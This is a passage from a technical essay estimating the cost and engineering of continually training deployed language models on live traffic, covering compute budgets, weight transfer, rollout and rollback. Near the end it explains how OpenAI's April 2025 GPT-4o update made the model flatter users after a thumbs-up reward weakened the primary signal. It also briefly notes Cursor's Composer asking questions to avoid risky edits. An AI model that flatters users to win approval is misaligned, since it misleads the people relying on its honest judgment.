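A large laboratory with long contracts probably pays less than the on-demand rate, and at 3 dollars per GPU-hour the cycle would cost 2,000 dollars. At the table's hourly rate, utilisation of 15 per cent would raise the chip time to about 1,800 GPU-hours and the cost to 8,100 dollars. Using the table's figures, a loop that ran every five hours all year would complete 1,752 cycles and cost 5.3 million dollars.

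### Long and cached prompts

The $2N$ rule leaves out attention, the part of the computation in which each token draws on all the earlier ones. The number of attention operations per token grows with the length of the text. In an illustrative model with 60 layers and attention vectors of 8,192 numbers, attention takes about 2 million operations for each earlier token ($4 \times 60 \times 8{,}192$). If the model has 32 billion active parameters, attention takes as many operations as the rest of the forward pass once there are about 33,000 earlier tokens. Some designs reduce this considerably. Attention also takes about three times as many operations in training as in a forward pass, so long texts increase the computation for both but leave the ratio between them at roughly 3.

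Caching changes the ratio. A coding agent resends the whole conversation each time it calls a tool, but the server keeps the intermediate results for the part it has already processed. Suppose a session starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of 50 calls adds 500 tokens of output and 500 of tool results. The customer's bill would list about 2.25 million tokens, nearly all of them cached. The final transcript has about 70,000 tokens, and the training system needs to process it only once.

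At Composer 2.5's standard prices, which include 0.20 dollars per million cached tokens, the customer would pay about 52 cents for this session. Training on the transcript would cost about 4 cents at the rate in the table, or 9 cents with attention included (arithmetic). A developer can therefore train on every session and still have an $f$ of only about 3 per cent, measured in billed tokens.

Caching can also increase the compute needed for training relative to serving. Suppose thousands of users ask questions about the same 50,000-token manual and receive 500-token replies. The server processes the manual once and reuses the result. The training system can't reuse that result for long, because it was computed with the old weights, and simple training software would process the manual again for every reply. It would then process 50,500 tokens per reply, while the server processed little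 more than 500, so the factor of 3 in the formula would become about 300. A developer would want software that groups such requests and processes the shared text once per update.

### A large public service

Google has published the newest figures for a large service. In May 2026 it was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products (Spider's Web, *Google pokazał swoją potęgę*, 2026). That included about 19 billion tokens a minute through the interfaces that outside developers use to access its models. By late October this developer traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

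Several models share that traffic, but a live loop trains one model at a time. The best single-model figure is for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched on 18 November. NDTV Profit reports that it processed more than 100 trillion tokens for developers within two weeks, or about 7 trillion a day.

Google's model sizes are not public, so the table below applies Composer 2.5's 32 billion active parameters, and the speed and price used above, to both volumes. All entries are calculated from these inputs. Google has its own chips, so the table uses the H100 only as a unit of measurement.

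| Share of tokens trained on | Neon: H100s busy all year | Neon: cost a year (million dollars) | All developer traffic: H100s busy all year | All developer traffic: cost a year (million dollars) | Added to serving bill (at $0.75f$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 1.6 | 256 | 10 | 0.075% |
| 1% | 400 | 16 | 2,560 | 100 | 0.75% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 160 | 25,600 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 100% | 40,000 | 1,600 | 256,000 | 10,000 | 75% |

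A model with ten times as many active parameters would need ten times as many chips and cost ten times as much, but the last column would stay the same. The bottom row is probably too high for a service with many agents, since billed tokens can include the same text many times.

A developer also has little reason to train at anything close to the scale in the bottom row. A loop of Composer's size uses 5 billion tokens every five hours, or 24 billion a day. That is about 0.3 per cent of Neon's early traffic and 0.05 per cent of all the developer traffic. The number of examples needed for a reliable update depends on how noisy they are, so a service with ten times as many users doesn't need ten times as many examples. The cost of the loop therefore depends mainly on the batch size and the number of updates, and it falls as a share of the serving bill as the service grows.

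### One attempt at each request

Real requests rarely allow the repeated attempts that reduce noise in simulated training. A user who asks for a fix wants one fix and would find it tiresome to compare eight. An agent's first attempt also changes the files, so a second attempt would start from different code. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the same obstacle in training models to use websites. A lab can give a thousand agents identical copies of a codebase, but it can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Building a business or winning a court case is even harder to repeat.

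The toy CodeBot from earlier shows what repetition is worth. It chooses repair A, worth 1, with probability 0.2, and repair B, worth 0.5, otherwise. The average update is 0.08, but a single user's contribution is either 0.8 or -0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Averaging over $B$ independent users divides the variance by $B$. If $\mu$ is the average update and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of one contribution, bringing the noise down to a fraction $r$ of the average requires

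$$B = \frac{\sigma^2}{r^2\mu^2}.$$

For noise half as large as the signal, that means 81 users.

Suppose the developer knows that CodeBot earns 0.6 on average for this request and subtracts 0.6 from every reward. The average update is still 0.08, but the individual contributions are now 0.32 and 0.02, and 9 samples are enough. In simulation, the developer can get that average by having CodeBot attempt the same request repeatedly.

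A developer training on live traffic has to subtract a less exact value, such as the average over all requests. If most other requests are harder and that average is 0.1, CodeBot needs 64 samples.

Users also add noise to the rewards, because two people can judge the same repair differently. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the number of samples needed rises from 9 to 34, even with the exact average.

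Large batches of long sessions can also contain few verdicts for their size. If every session were as long as the 70,000-token example above, 5 billion tokens would be about 71,000 sessions, many with no clear reaction from the user. Short chat replies would provide far more verdicts for the same computation.

This weakens one economic argument for live training. *The next big breakthrough* puts inference, the work of running trained models, at 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's compute, without citing a source, and calls it a waste that this work does nothing to improve the model. Reusing it does save compute on each token. If generating a token takes 1 unit of compute, training on it takes 0.75 at the assumed utilisation, so a token from live traffic takes 0.75 units and a simulated one takes 1.75. But in the toy case, 64 live samples take 48 units and 9 simulated ones take about 16, a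 third as much, before counting the cost of the simulated environment. The realism of live users and projects is therefore the better reason for live training.

### What the simple figure leaves out

A developer might try to recover the advantage of repeated attempts by generating extra replies to users' requests that the users never see. Since no user reacts to them, a reward model has to score them. Let $G$ be the number of attempts per request, including the one the user saw, and let $\rho$ be the active size of the reward model relative to the policy. If the reward model reads text as efficiently as the training system does, the overhead becomes

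$$f\left[(G-1) + (3+\rho)\,G\,\frac{u_s}{u_t}\right].$$

With one attempt and no reward model, this reduces to the earlier formula. With eight attempts, a reward model as large as the policy and the same utilisation as before, the overhead is $15f$. Training on 1 per cent of traffic then adds 15 per cent to the serving bill instead of 0.75 per cent, which removes most of the advantage of using text the fleet has already generated. Scoring only the original reply is much cheaper, raising the overhead from $0.75f$ to $f$. Having models debate every answer, as one safety proposal would require, means paying for generation again.

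The update itself can also take more than $6N$ operations per token. Training systems often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, which adds $2N$. Many methods also compare the policy with an older copy of itself to keep it from drifting too far, and running that copy adds another $2N$. Together, these additions bring the total to $10N$, an increase of two thirds.

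Training memory depends on the full trillion parameters, because the optimiser keeps records for every weight, active or not. A common arrangement uses 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's records. For 1.04 trillion parameters, that comes to about 16.6 terabytes, which would fill 208 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the memory needed to process text. A serving copy at two bytes per weight needs an eighth of that. Training a small adapter avoids most of the optimiser's memory and about a third of the operations, but limits what the update can change.

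Idle GPUs may cost more than anything else in the worked example. The 670 GPU-hours of computation would take 208 H100s more than three hours of each five-hour cycle, but would take 1,000 H100s only 40 minutes. If the 1,000 GPUs then sat idle until the next batch, the developer would pay for 5,000 GPU-hours per cycle, and the yearly bill would rise from 5.3 million to 39 million dollars (arithmetic). Giving the GPUs other work between updates would avoid most of this extra cost.

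The cost of failed runs and experiments is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu find that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If a live loop needed experiments in the same proportion, it would cost four to ten times as much as the successful updates alone, or 23 to 55 million dollars a year for a model of Composer's size. That estimate is probably too high for a loop that repeats a settled training recipe, but about right for a team still working out the recipe.

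The loop also needs engineers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about 1 billion dollars on staff to run its models while GPT-5 was its main model, and 4 billion on inference compute. Epoch AI had to guess how much of OpenAI's stock compensation to include in the staff figure. For a loop of Composer's size, thirty people at an assumed 500,000 dollars each would cost 15 million dollars a year, nearly three times the cost of the computation alone.

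### How the overhead compares with laboratories' budgets

Anthropic's IPO filing is the most detailed recent account of a frontier laboratory's spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion of this, at most 27 per cent, on serving customers. The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 per cent, and that free access to Claude accounted for most of the rest.

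If Anthropic trained on 10 per cent of its paying customers' tokens, the updates would cost about 180 million dollars over those six months at the favourable $0.75f$, or 2 per cent of the compute bill. At the unfavourable $4f$, they would cost about 950 million, or 11 per cent. Training on 1 per cent of the tokens would cost 0.2 to 1.1 per cent of the bill. Training on all of them would cost 20 per cent of the bill in the favourable case and more than the whole bill in the unfavourable one (all arithmetic).

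OpenAI spends a larger share on inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent 3 billion dollars on training compute, 1 billion on research compute and 1.8 billion on inference, so inference made up 31 per cent of the total. Leaked accounts for 2025, described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, list 19.18 billion dollars for research and development and 7.5 billion for cost of revenue. These categories don't correspond exactly to training and inference, so the accounts don't refute the even split. If half of all compute goes to inference, training on 10 per cent of tokens at $0.75f$ would take just under 4 per cent of the total.

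Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.58 million H100s at the end of 2025, though the estimate is very uncertain. Training on a tenth of Google's developer traffic would occupy about 1.6 per cent of that capacity, which also looks modest. Training on all of the traffic would occupy 16 per cent, which would be a serious sacrifice for any laboratory.

Rental prices may understate the cost for a company that is short of chips. Anthropic says in its filing that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. Tom's Hardware puts its revenue for the half-year at 16.29 billion dollars, or about 6.80 dollars for every dollar spent on serving. If the company took machines from serving to run a live loop, each dollar of training could displace several dollars of sales. Taking them from research would delay experiments instead, but that seems easier because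 two thirds of the compute already goes to research and internal use.

The cost would be a larger share of a smaller company's spending. MiniMax spent 141 million dollars on research compute in a year, according to Denain and Wu. The updates alone in a Composer-sized loop would cost about 4 per cent of that, but reserving a cluster of 1,000 H100s that sat mostly idle would cost 28 per cent.

### Is reinforcement learning too expensive to repeat?

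In the conference slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan (2025) calls post-training by reinforcement learning "massive and expensive" and writes that it "cannot be done repeatedly!" A later version of the slides keeps the claim, but neither version includes a cost figure.

Published costs for such runs are rare. In a rough illustration, Epoch AI puts pre-training for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at around $200 million and post-training at $2 million. It says new methods made it worthwhile to spend far more on post-training from about September 2024, so recent post-training runs probably cost much more than $2 million.

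Even at $2 million per run, repeating a full run every five hours would cost $3.5 billion a year (about 1,750 runs), and no laboratory could collect the data and finish the training in five hours. Chan is right if "repeatedly" means redoing all of post-training after every batch of user feedback.

A small update starts from the current checkpoint and trains on one new batch. At 3,000 dollars per update, the same 2 million dollars would pay for about 670 updates, enough for four and a half months of five-hour cycles. The added cost of idle machines and experiments could shorten that to a few weeks, but a laboratory that spends billions on compute could still afford it. Cursor has also run such updates, on a model that may be smaller. The slide is wrong about cost if it means that laboratories can't keep applying reinforcement learning to a deployed model.

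Chan's underlying concern is safety, which making updates cheap doesn't address. Chan points out that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken the good behaviour a model learned in post-training. If live updates gradually weakened that behaviour, the developer might have to repeat the expensive training after all.

One remedy for forgetting that Chan lists is to mix material from earlier training into the new batches. If each cycle included 5 billion tokens of fresh attempts at the original post-training tasks, generating them would cost about 4,000 dollars and training on them another 3,000, raising the cycle's cost from 3,000 dollars to 10,000 (arithmetic). That is still cheap for a frontier laboratory, but nobody has shown that this amount, or any other, would preserve a model's behaviour through a thousand consecutive updates.

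## Moving new weights into service, and taking them back

A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A link of 400 gigabits a second, a common speed inside an AI cluster, transfers that in 20 seconds, while a 10-gigabit link takes 800 seconds. Two-byte weights double both times. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has just under 3 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would take about a minute to transfer on the fast link and about 40 minutes on the slow one. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) report in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that they had to redesign parts of their training software to handle a model of that size.

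Transfers between data centres can be much slower. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of 87.5 minutes for sending a full trillion-parameter checkpoint from one Amazon cloud region to another through shared storage. At two bytes per weight, that is an effective speed of about 3 gigabits a second. The transfer would take 29 per cent of a five-hour cycle, which is inconvenient but wouldn't rule out a live loop.

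### Twenty seconds for Kimi K2

Moonshot has published open-source software for loading new weights into machines that are already running a model. According to its documentation, *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), the software first loads a piece of the model from ordinary memory into GPU memory, then broadcasts it to all the GPUs. The serving program on each machine then copies the part it needs over its old weights. The software handles several pieces at once if there is spare GPU memory, and otherwise runs these steps one after another.

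Moonshot says that updating the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 takes about 20 seconds "across thousands of GPUs". It doesn't name the chips, but it also publishes a smaller benchmark on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. With 8-bit weights and 256 H20s running 16 copies of the model, the update took 16.04 seconds. An earlier version, documented in *Checkpoint Engine*, took 21.50 seconds on the same number of chips.

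A single copy on 16 H20s took 14.36 seconds, so fifteen more copies added less than two seconds. Every GPU receives the same broadcast, so the time depends mostly on the model's size and hardly at all on the number of copies. The timing appears to start when the weights are already in the servers' ordinary memory, so it would exclude the time needed to transfer them from a distant training cluster.

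Other systems are faster because they send each GPU only its own part of the model. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports a cut in update time from 53 to 7.2 seconds for Kimi K2, but each training process needs an extra 32 gigabytes of system memory. vLLM (2026), an open-source serving project, reports 7.53 seconds for the same model at two bytes per weight, on 48 machines with eight H100s each.

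All these figures come from reinforcement learning clusters, where the developer makes all the requests and can pause every machine for a few seconds without affecting users. The group of machines is also often fixed when training starts. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) describes the fixed group as an obstacle to replacing failed machines and adding new ones, and presents a new transfer system that removes this limitation. A public fleet has to add and remove machines every day as demand changes.

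### Changing the weights in the middle of a reply

In reinforcement learning on long answers, GPUs are partly idle while the slowest rollouts finish. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) avoids this wait by updating the weights during generation. The generating machines pause briefly, receive the new weights and continue the same unfinished answers. If an update arrives every 500 tokens, four successive checkpoints each write part of a 2,000-token answer.

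Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using 48 H100s to generate answers and 80 to train. Their method reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional setup that made 32 updates per batch of answers. The factor of two is approximate because they estimated the conventional setup's speed from smaller runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also found this method consistently better than alternating between generation and training. Performance improved faster and leveled off at a higher point.

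When a server updates its weights partway through an answer, its cached results for the earlier tokens (the KV cache) still come from the old weights. Piché and colleagues kept the old cache and found that the output probabilities were only slightly further from those of the newest model than when they recomputed it. They tested a small model on answers of at most 2,048 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about an agent with hours of history.

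A five-hour live loop has little need to update weights in mid-reply, because an ordinary chat reply takes seconds or minutes and a server can finish it with the old weights before switching. Mid-reply updates would matter more for online learning in the strict sense, where new weights could arrive while thousands of users were still waiting for their answers to finish.

### Sending only the weights that changed

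One reinforcement learning step usually leaves about 99 per cent of the weights on the serving machines unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes this to rounding. The training system keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, and nearly all of these copies change at every step. But the model runs on 16-bit copies in the BF16 format, which can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight.

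For a weight near 0.02, for example, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A typical update in this kind of training is at most about 0.000003, so moving the weight to the next value would take about 40 updates of that size in the same direction. These small changes add up in the precise copy until the rounded value changes.

A training system can therefore send a list of positions and new values. If a fraction $\rho$ of $N$ weights has changed, and each entry needs $b_v$ bytes for the value and $b_i$ for the position, the update takes

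$$\rho N (b_v + b_i)$$

bytes. For a trillion weights, with 1 per cent changed, two bytes per value and four per position, that comes to 60 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, show that compression can bring an entry down to 3.2 bytes, which would make it 32 gigabytes. They also checked on a 30-billion-parameter model that the rebuilt weights matched a full transfer bit for bit throughout a 500-step run.

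The saving is greatest over slow networks. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) measures the stages separately and uses those measurements to calculate the total time for three link speeds. Hu and colleagues measured one model and projected the result to a larger one.

| Model and network | Whole model | Changed weights only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 0.1 gigabits a second | 8,741 s | 477 s | *AReaL-DTE*, derived |
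| 30 billion, 1 gigabit a second | 1,080 s | 71 s | *AReaL-DTE*, derived |
| 30 billion, 10 gigabits a second | 314 s | 31 s | *AReaL-DTE*, derived |
| 106 billion, cluster without its fast network mode | 45.6 s | 2.26 s | Hu and colleagues, measured |
| 671 billion, the same network | nearly 5 min | about 10.5 s | Hu and colleagues, projected |

The three *AReaL-DTE* rows imply that about 26 seconds go to work that a faster link would not shorten, such as finding, packing and applying the changes. That is most of the 31 seconds on the 10-gigabit link.

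Cursor has used partial updates at the trillion-parameter scale. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, it sent the changes after every step through Amazon's storage service to clusters in the United States and Europe, and each cluster rebuilt the weights. *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts each update at "a handful of gigabytes", well below the 32 gigabytes calculated above. Coarser number formats could explain the difference. Hu and colleagues found that only 0.0655 per cent of weights changed per step in an 8-bit format. At three bytes per changed weight, an update to a trillion weights would be about 2 gigabytes.

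Jiang and colleagues tested transfers in which 3 or 5 per cent of the weights changed, more than they saw in any real training run. For models of 30 billion to a trillion parameters, updates were 12 to 40 times faster than sending the full checkpoint through the same storage. At those speeds, the 87.5-minute transfer would take about two to seven minutes (arithmetic).

If a live cycle contains several training steps, more weights will have changed by the time the developer deploys a checkpoint. Miahi and Belilovsky still found more than 98 per cent of weights unchanged after eight steps in models of up to 7 billion parameters. That is encouraging for a loop that makes only a few updates per cycle, as Cursor's probably does. A much higher learning rate would reduce the savings.

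### What a public fleet adds

Copying the weights takes only a small part of the time needed to put a new machine into service. NVIDIA reports that a new copy of DeepSeek-V4 Pro took 8 minutes to start, and that fetching its weights and compiled code from a running copy cut this to 1 minute 44 seconds, of which the fetching took less than 10 seconds. If a developer replaced 50 copies at a time in a fleet of 1,000, the whole change would take 160 minutes at the old speed and about 35 at the new one. Overwriting weights in place avoids most of the start-up work, but each machine still has to stop serving requests briefly.

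Conversations in progress are harder to move. The developer can let each one finish on the checkpoint it started on. If some agent sessions last eight hours and a new checkpoint arrives every five hours, two or three versions will always be in service, each with its own group of machines. The developer can also switch checkpoints between messages or tool calls. The user then gets a slightly different model partway through a task, and that model has to continue from a plan it might not have chosen.

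Switching weights also makes cached results out of date. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a serving library, used for both customers and reinforcement learning, that empties its cache at every weight update during training so that it never mixes versions. Emptying the cache on a public fleet means reprocessing every open conversation. For 100,000 sessions of 50,000 tokens each, a model of Composer 2.5's size would need about 220 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier, leaving out attention. That costs about $1,000, a third as much as the training computation for the cycle. Reprocessing every session at once would occupy 4,000 H100s for more than three minutes, during which users would notice the delay, but a gradual release spreads out the load.

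Number formats cause a less visible problem. Developers often serve a model with 8-bit or even 4-bit weights, because smaller weights are faster to read from memory. If a single training step changes only 0.0655 per cent of the weights in an 8-bit format, users may receive little of what the more precise copy used in training has learned. Jiang and colleagues point out the opposite problem in formats that multiply a whole group of weights by a shared scale, where changing the scale alters many weights at once.

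Small numerical differences between training and serving can also spoil the training. Composer 2's training system reproduces the 4-bit arithmetic of its serving software. Cursor found that using a faster but less exact division in the conversion to 4-bit numbers made training diverge after roughly a hundred steps. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to different experts in training and serving, so Cursor records which experts the serving software used and makes the training system use almost the same ones.

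Recording those choices for live traffic would take a lot of storage. In an illustrative model with 60 expert layers and eight experts chosen per layer, each token needs 480 entries, or 960 bytes at two bytes per entry. A cycle of 5 billion tokens would produce 4.8 terabytes, several times the size of the model.

Many services also run a small draft model to speed up generation. The draft proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those up to the first it rejects. If the large model accepts each proposal with probability $a$, a draft of $k$ tokens yields on average

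$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens per pass, including one from the large model. With four proposals and $a=0.8$, that is 3.4 tokens. If live training moves the large model away from the draft and $a$ falls to 0.7, it is 2.8, so generation slows by about 18 per cent. Properly implemented checking keeps the answers correct, but the developer would have to retrain the draft every so often to keep the service fast.

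### Three bugs on three kinds of chip

Large laboratories also serve the same model on several kinds of hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and each kind needs its own optimised software. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how long it took to find them.

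From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers set up for a much longer context. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

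The second bug began on 25 August with a faulty setting on TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, such as a Thai word in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

Anthropic introduced the third bug while trying to fix another problem. It rewrote the code that selects tokens on TPUs and removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been hiding a compiler fault. The fault could remove the most probable token from consideration. Whether it appeared depended on details such as how many requests the chip was processing together, and could depend on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

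Anthropic had the usual protections, including benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also varied by platform, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

Anthropic attributes all of this to infrastructure. A live training loop would have made the investigation considerably harder. With a five-hour cycle, it would have released about 140 checkpoints between 5 August and the routing fix on 4 September, and each would have been another possible cause. It would also have trained the model on users' reactions to the faulty answers. If a programmer rejects an edit because the server inserted a random character, training on a simple reward lowers the probability of the whole edit, including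 the parts the model got right.

Live training offers an extra check because the training system recalculates the probability of each token in the log. A nonsensical token from a faulty server would be extremely unlikely. If one type of chip produced an unusual number of such tokens, engineers would suspect the serving software and could exclude the affected data. The routing error would have been harder to catch this way, since each token in the resulting answers may have looked plausible.

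### Why a recommender can update every minute

Companies were continuously updating very large models in production long before anyone tried it with chatbots. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes ByteDance's system for recommending videos and advertisements. Its models usually take up several terabytes, most of it for embedding tables, which store a separate list of numbers for each user, video or other item. A smaller neural network, shared by all users, turns those numbers into a prediction.

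ByteDance sent changed embeddings to the serving machines about once a minute and the shared network once a day, preferably when traffic was low. Liu and colleagues give the example of a one-minute update that changes 100,000 entries, each holding 1,024 four-byte numbers, which comes to about 400 megabytes.

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of frequent updates on a public advertising dataset. They used AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4 per cent without online updates, 79.66 with updates every five hours, 79.78 with hourly updates and 79.80 with updates every half hour. More than half of the gain therefore came from updating every five hours, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates made almost no difference. In a week-long test on a live advertising model, online training raised AUC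 by 14 to 18 per cent over batch training. The results don't include the scores behind those percentages, so it is difficult to tell why the gain was so much larger.

This design doesn't carry over directly to a language model. When someone watches a cooking video, Monolith can update the entries for that person and that video and leave millions of others alone. A language model has no separate entry for each user, and all users share its weights. Hu and colleagues found that over 94 per cent of a language model's weight matrices and other parameter blocks contained at least one changed value after each update. Sending only the changed values makes the transfer smaller, but the update still changes the model for every user.

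The separate entries also limit the damage when a machine fails. Liu and colleagues consider a model with 15 million daily users, stored across 1,000 machines and backed up once a day. If one machine fails every ten days, each failure loses a day of updates for about 15,000 users, which ByteDance found acceptable. ByteDance could also serve new embeddings with a day-old shared network without a noticeable loss in performance. Nobody has shown that a language model would tolerate a similar mixture of old and new parts over many updates. Newer recommenders that generate suggestions with a large transformer have more of their weights in the shared part, so they too would lose some of Monolith's advantage.

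Monolith's method of matching delayed feedback to earlier requests should be easier to reuse. A customer may take days to buy something, so ByteDance gives each request a unique key, stores the request's details on disk and joins them to the purchase when it happens. A coding company could do the same when a programmer deletes a model's edit a week later, joining the deletion to the request that produced the edit.

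### Taking a checkpoint back

The imaginary CodeBot is running checkpoint 41, and checkpoint 42 has passed the automated tests. The developer loads 42 onto machines that handle 1 per cent of requests and keeps 41 everywhere else. Monitoring software compares the two groups on rejected edits, failed tool calls, complaints and response times. If the results stay normal, the developer increases 42's share of the traffic in stages.

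If an alarm goes off, the router stops sending new requests to machines with checkpoint 42. Those machines finish or cancel their current replies, reload 41 and delete the results that 42 left in the cache. The developer checks that each machine has the right version before sending it requests again. The reload should take tens of seconds if the servers keep a copy of 41 in ordinary memory, judging by Moonshot's benchmark.

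Noticing the fault can take far longer. Suppose CodeBot receives a million requests an hour, so checkpoint 42 handles 10,000, and users normally complain about 1 per cent of replies. Suppose a fault then affects 0.8 per cent of requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did at first, and raises the complaint rate for those requests to 10 per cent. Each hour, the developer would expect 100 ordinary complaints and about 7 more because of the fault, but the total typically varies by about 10 through chance. The extra complaints would take about 17 hours to reach three standard deviations, a common alarm threshold. By then, a five-hour loop would have produced three more checkpoints.

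With 10 per cent of traffic on the new checkpoint, the same alarm would go off in less than two hours, but ten times as many people would use the faulty model in each of those hours. Users may also never complain about a fault they like. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, which not every user would report.

Partial updates make version control more important because each one fits only the checkpoint it was calculated from. A machine that missed an update can't simply apply the next. Jiang and colleagues' system advances the official version, and the record of it on the training side, only after all the current receiving machines have applied the update. After an interruption, the system resends the complete set of new values and overwrites whatever the failed attempt left behind.

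Jiang and colleagues' encoding could also make it quick to reverse an update. For most weights, they send a mask that marks which bits to flip. If the old value ends in 0101 and the new one in 0110, the mask ends in 0011, and applying it again restores the old value. An operator who kept the masks could undo recent updates in reverse order. For the two mixture-of-experts models they analysed, the masks cover over 96 per cent by size, and the operator would need to save the old values for the rest. After many small updates, reloading a complete checkpoint would probably be simpler.

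### What the training side must restore

To roll back an update, a company that trains only occasionally only needs to restore the old weights on its serving machines. With continual training, the developer also has to return the training system to a safe state, because the training loop would soon release another checkpoint.

A rollback first restores the precise weights, which nobody can recover from the rounded ones on the serving machines. It also has to restore the optimiser's records. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps a running average of recent gradients and uses it to set the direction in which each weight moves. With the standard setting, each step keeps 90 per cent of the old average. Suppose a series of bad batches has pushed a weight steadily in one direction. If the developer restores the weight but not the average, the next steps will push it the same way by 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and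 so on of a normal step, even if the new data favour no direction. These add up to about nine normal steps in the wrong direction, which could cancel much of the rollback in a loop that makes only a few updates per cycle.

The 32-bit weights and Adam's two running averages take 12 bytes per parameter, or 12.5 terabytes for a model of Composer 2.5's size. Saving them every five hours for a month would take 1,800 terabytes and cost about $36,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. Sending only the changes would not help much, because nearly all the 32-bit values change at every step. Many machines would have to write their parts at the same time, because a single 10-gigabit link would need almost three hours for each save.

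The developer also needs to know which version of the reward produced each update, including any reward model and the rules for discarding data. If the reward caused the fault, retraining from the old checkpoint will probably reproduce it. Cursor had to change the reward when Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits. After such a change, the developer must rescore old interactions or leave them out, since their scores came from the faulty version.

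Finally, the developer has to deal with data gathered by the bad checkpoint. Suppose CodeBot's fault began with checkpoint 42 and the alarm went off at 45. Checkpoints 43 to 45 have trained on replies from a faulty predecessor, so the developer goes back to 41 and sets aside everything that 42 to 45 produced. Some of the failures may be useful as examples of what to avoid, but they are off-policy for 41 and need the corrections described earlier. The developer can sort these records only if each one carries a version label. In simulated training, Cursor saves groups of attempts with the version of the policy that produced them, so that training can resume after a crash.

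In simulation, Cursor can also save the state of the practice environment and return to it, but a developer cannot roll back live users' projects. Programmers will have built on some of checkpoint 42's edits, conversations will still contain its replies, and a memory feature may have stored its notes. When those users return, the restored checkpoint 41 will read all of this, and the new interactions will enter the training data labeled as checkpoint 41's. A careful developer would therefore exclude conversations that began with the bad checkpoint, including the parts that checkpoint 41 handled after the rollback.

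## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and how large laboratories refresh models

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an entire version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because an update had made it flatter users. The update was a periodic refresh, released four weeks after the previous one, so it isn't an example of continual training. It is still relevant because OpenAI trained the model partly on users' reactions, tested it on live traffic, reversed it within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

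### What OpenAI changed in training

By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, mostly to change the model's personality and make it more helpful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff test many small adjustments to the training process separately, combine the promising ones in a single model and then evaluate that model for release. The training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

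The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the honest reply leads by

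$$0.2(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.6w.$$

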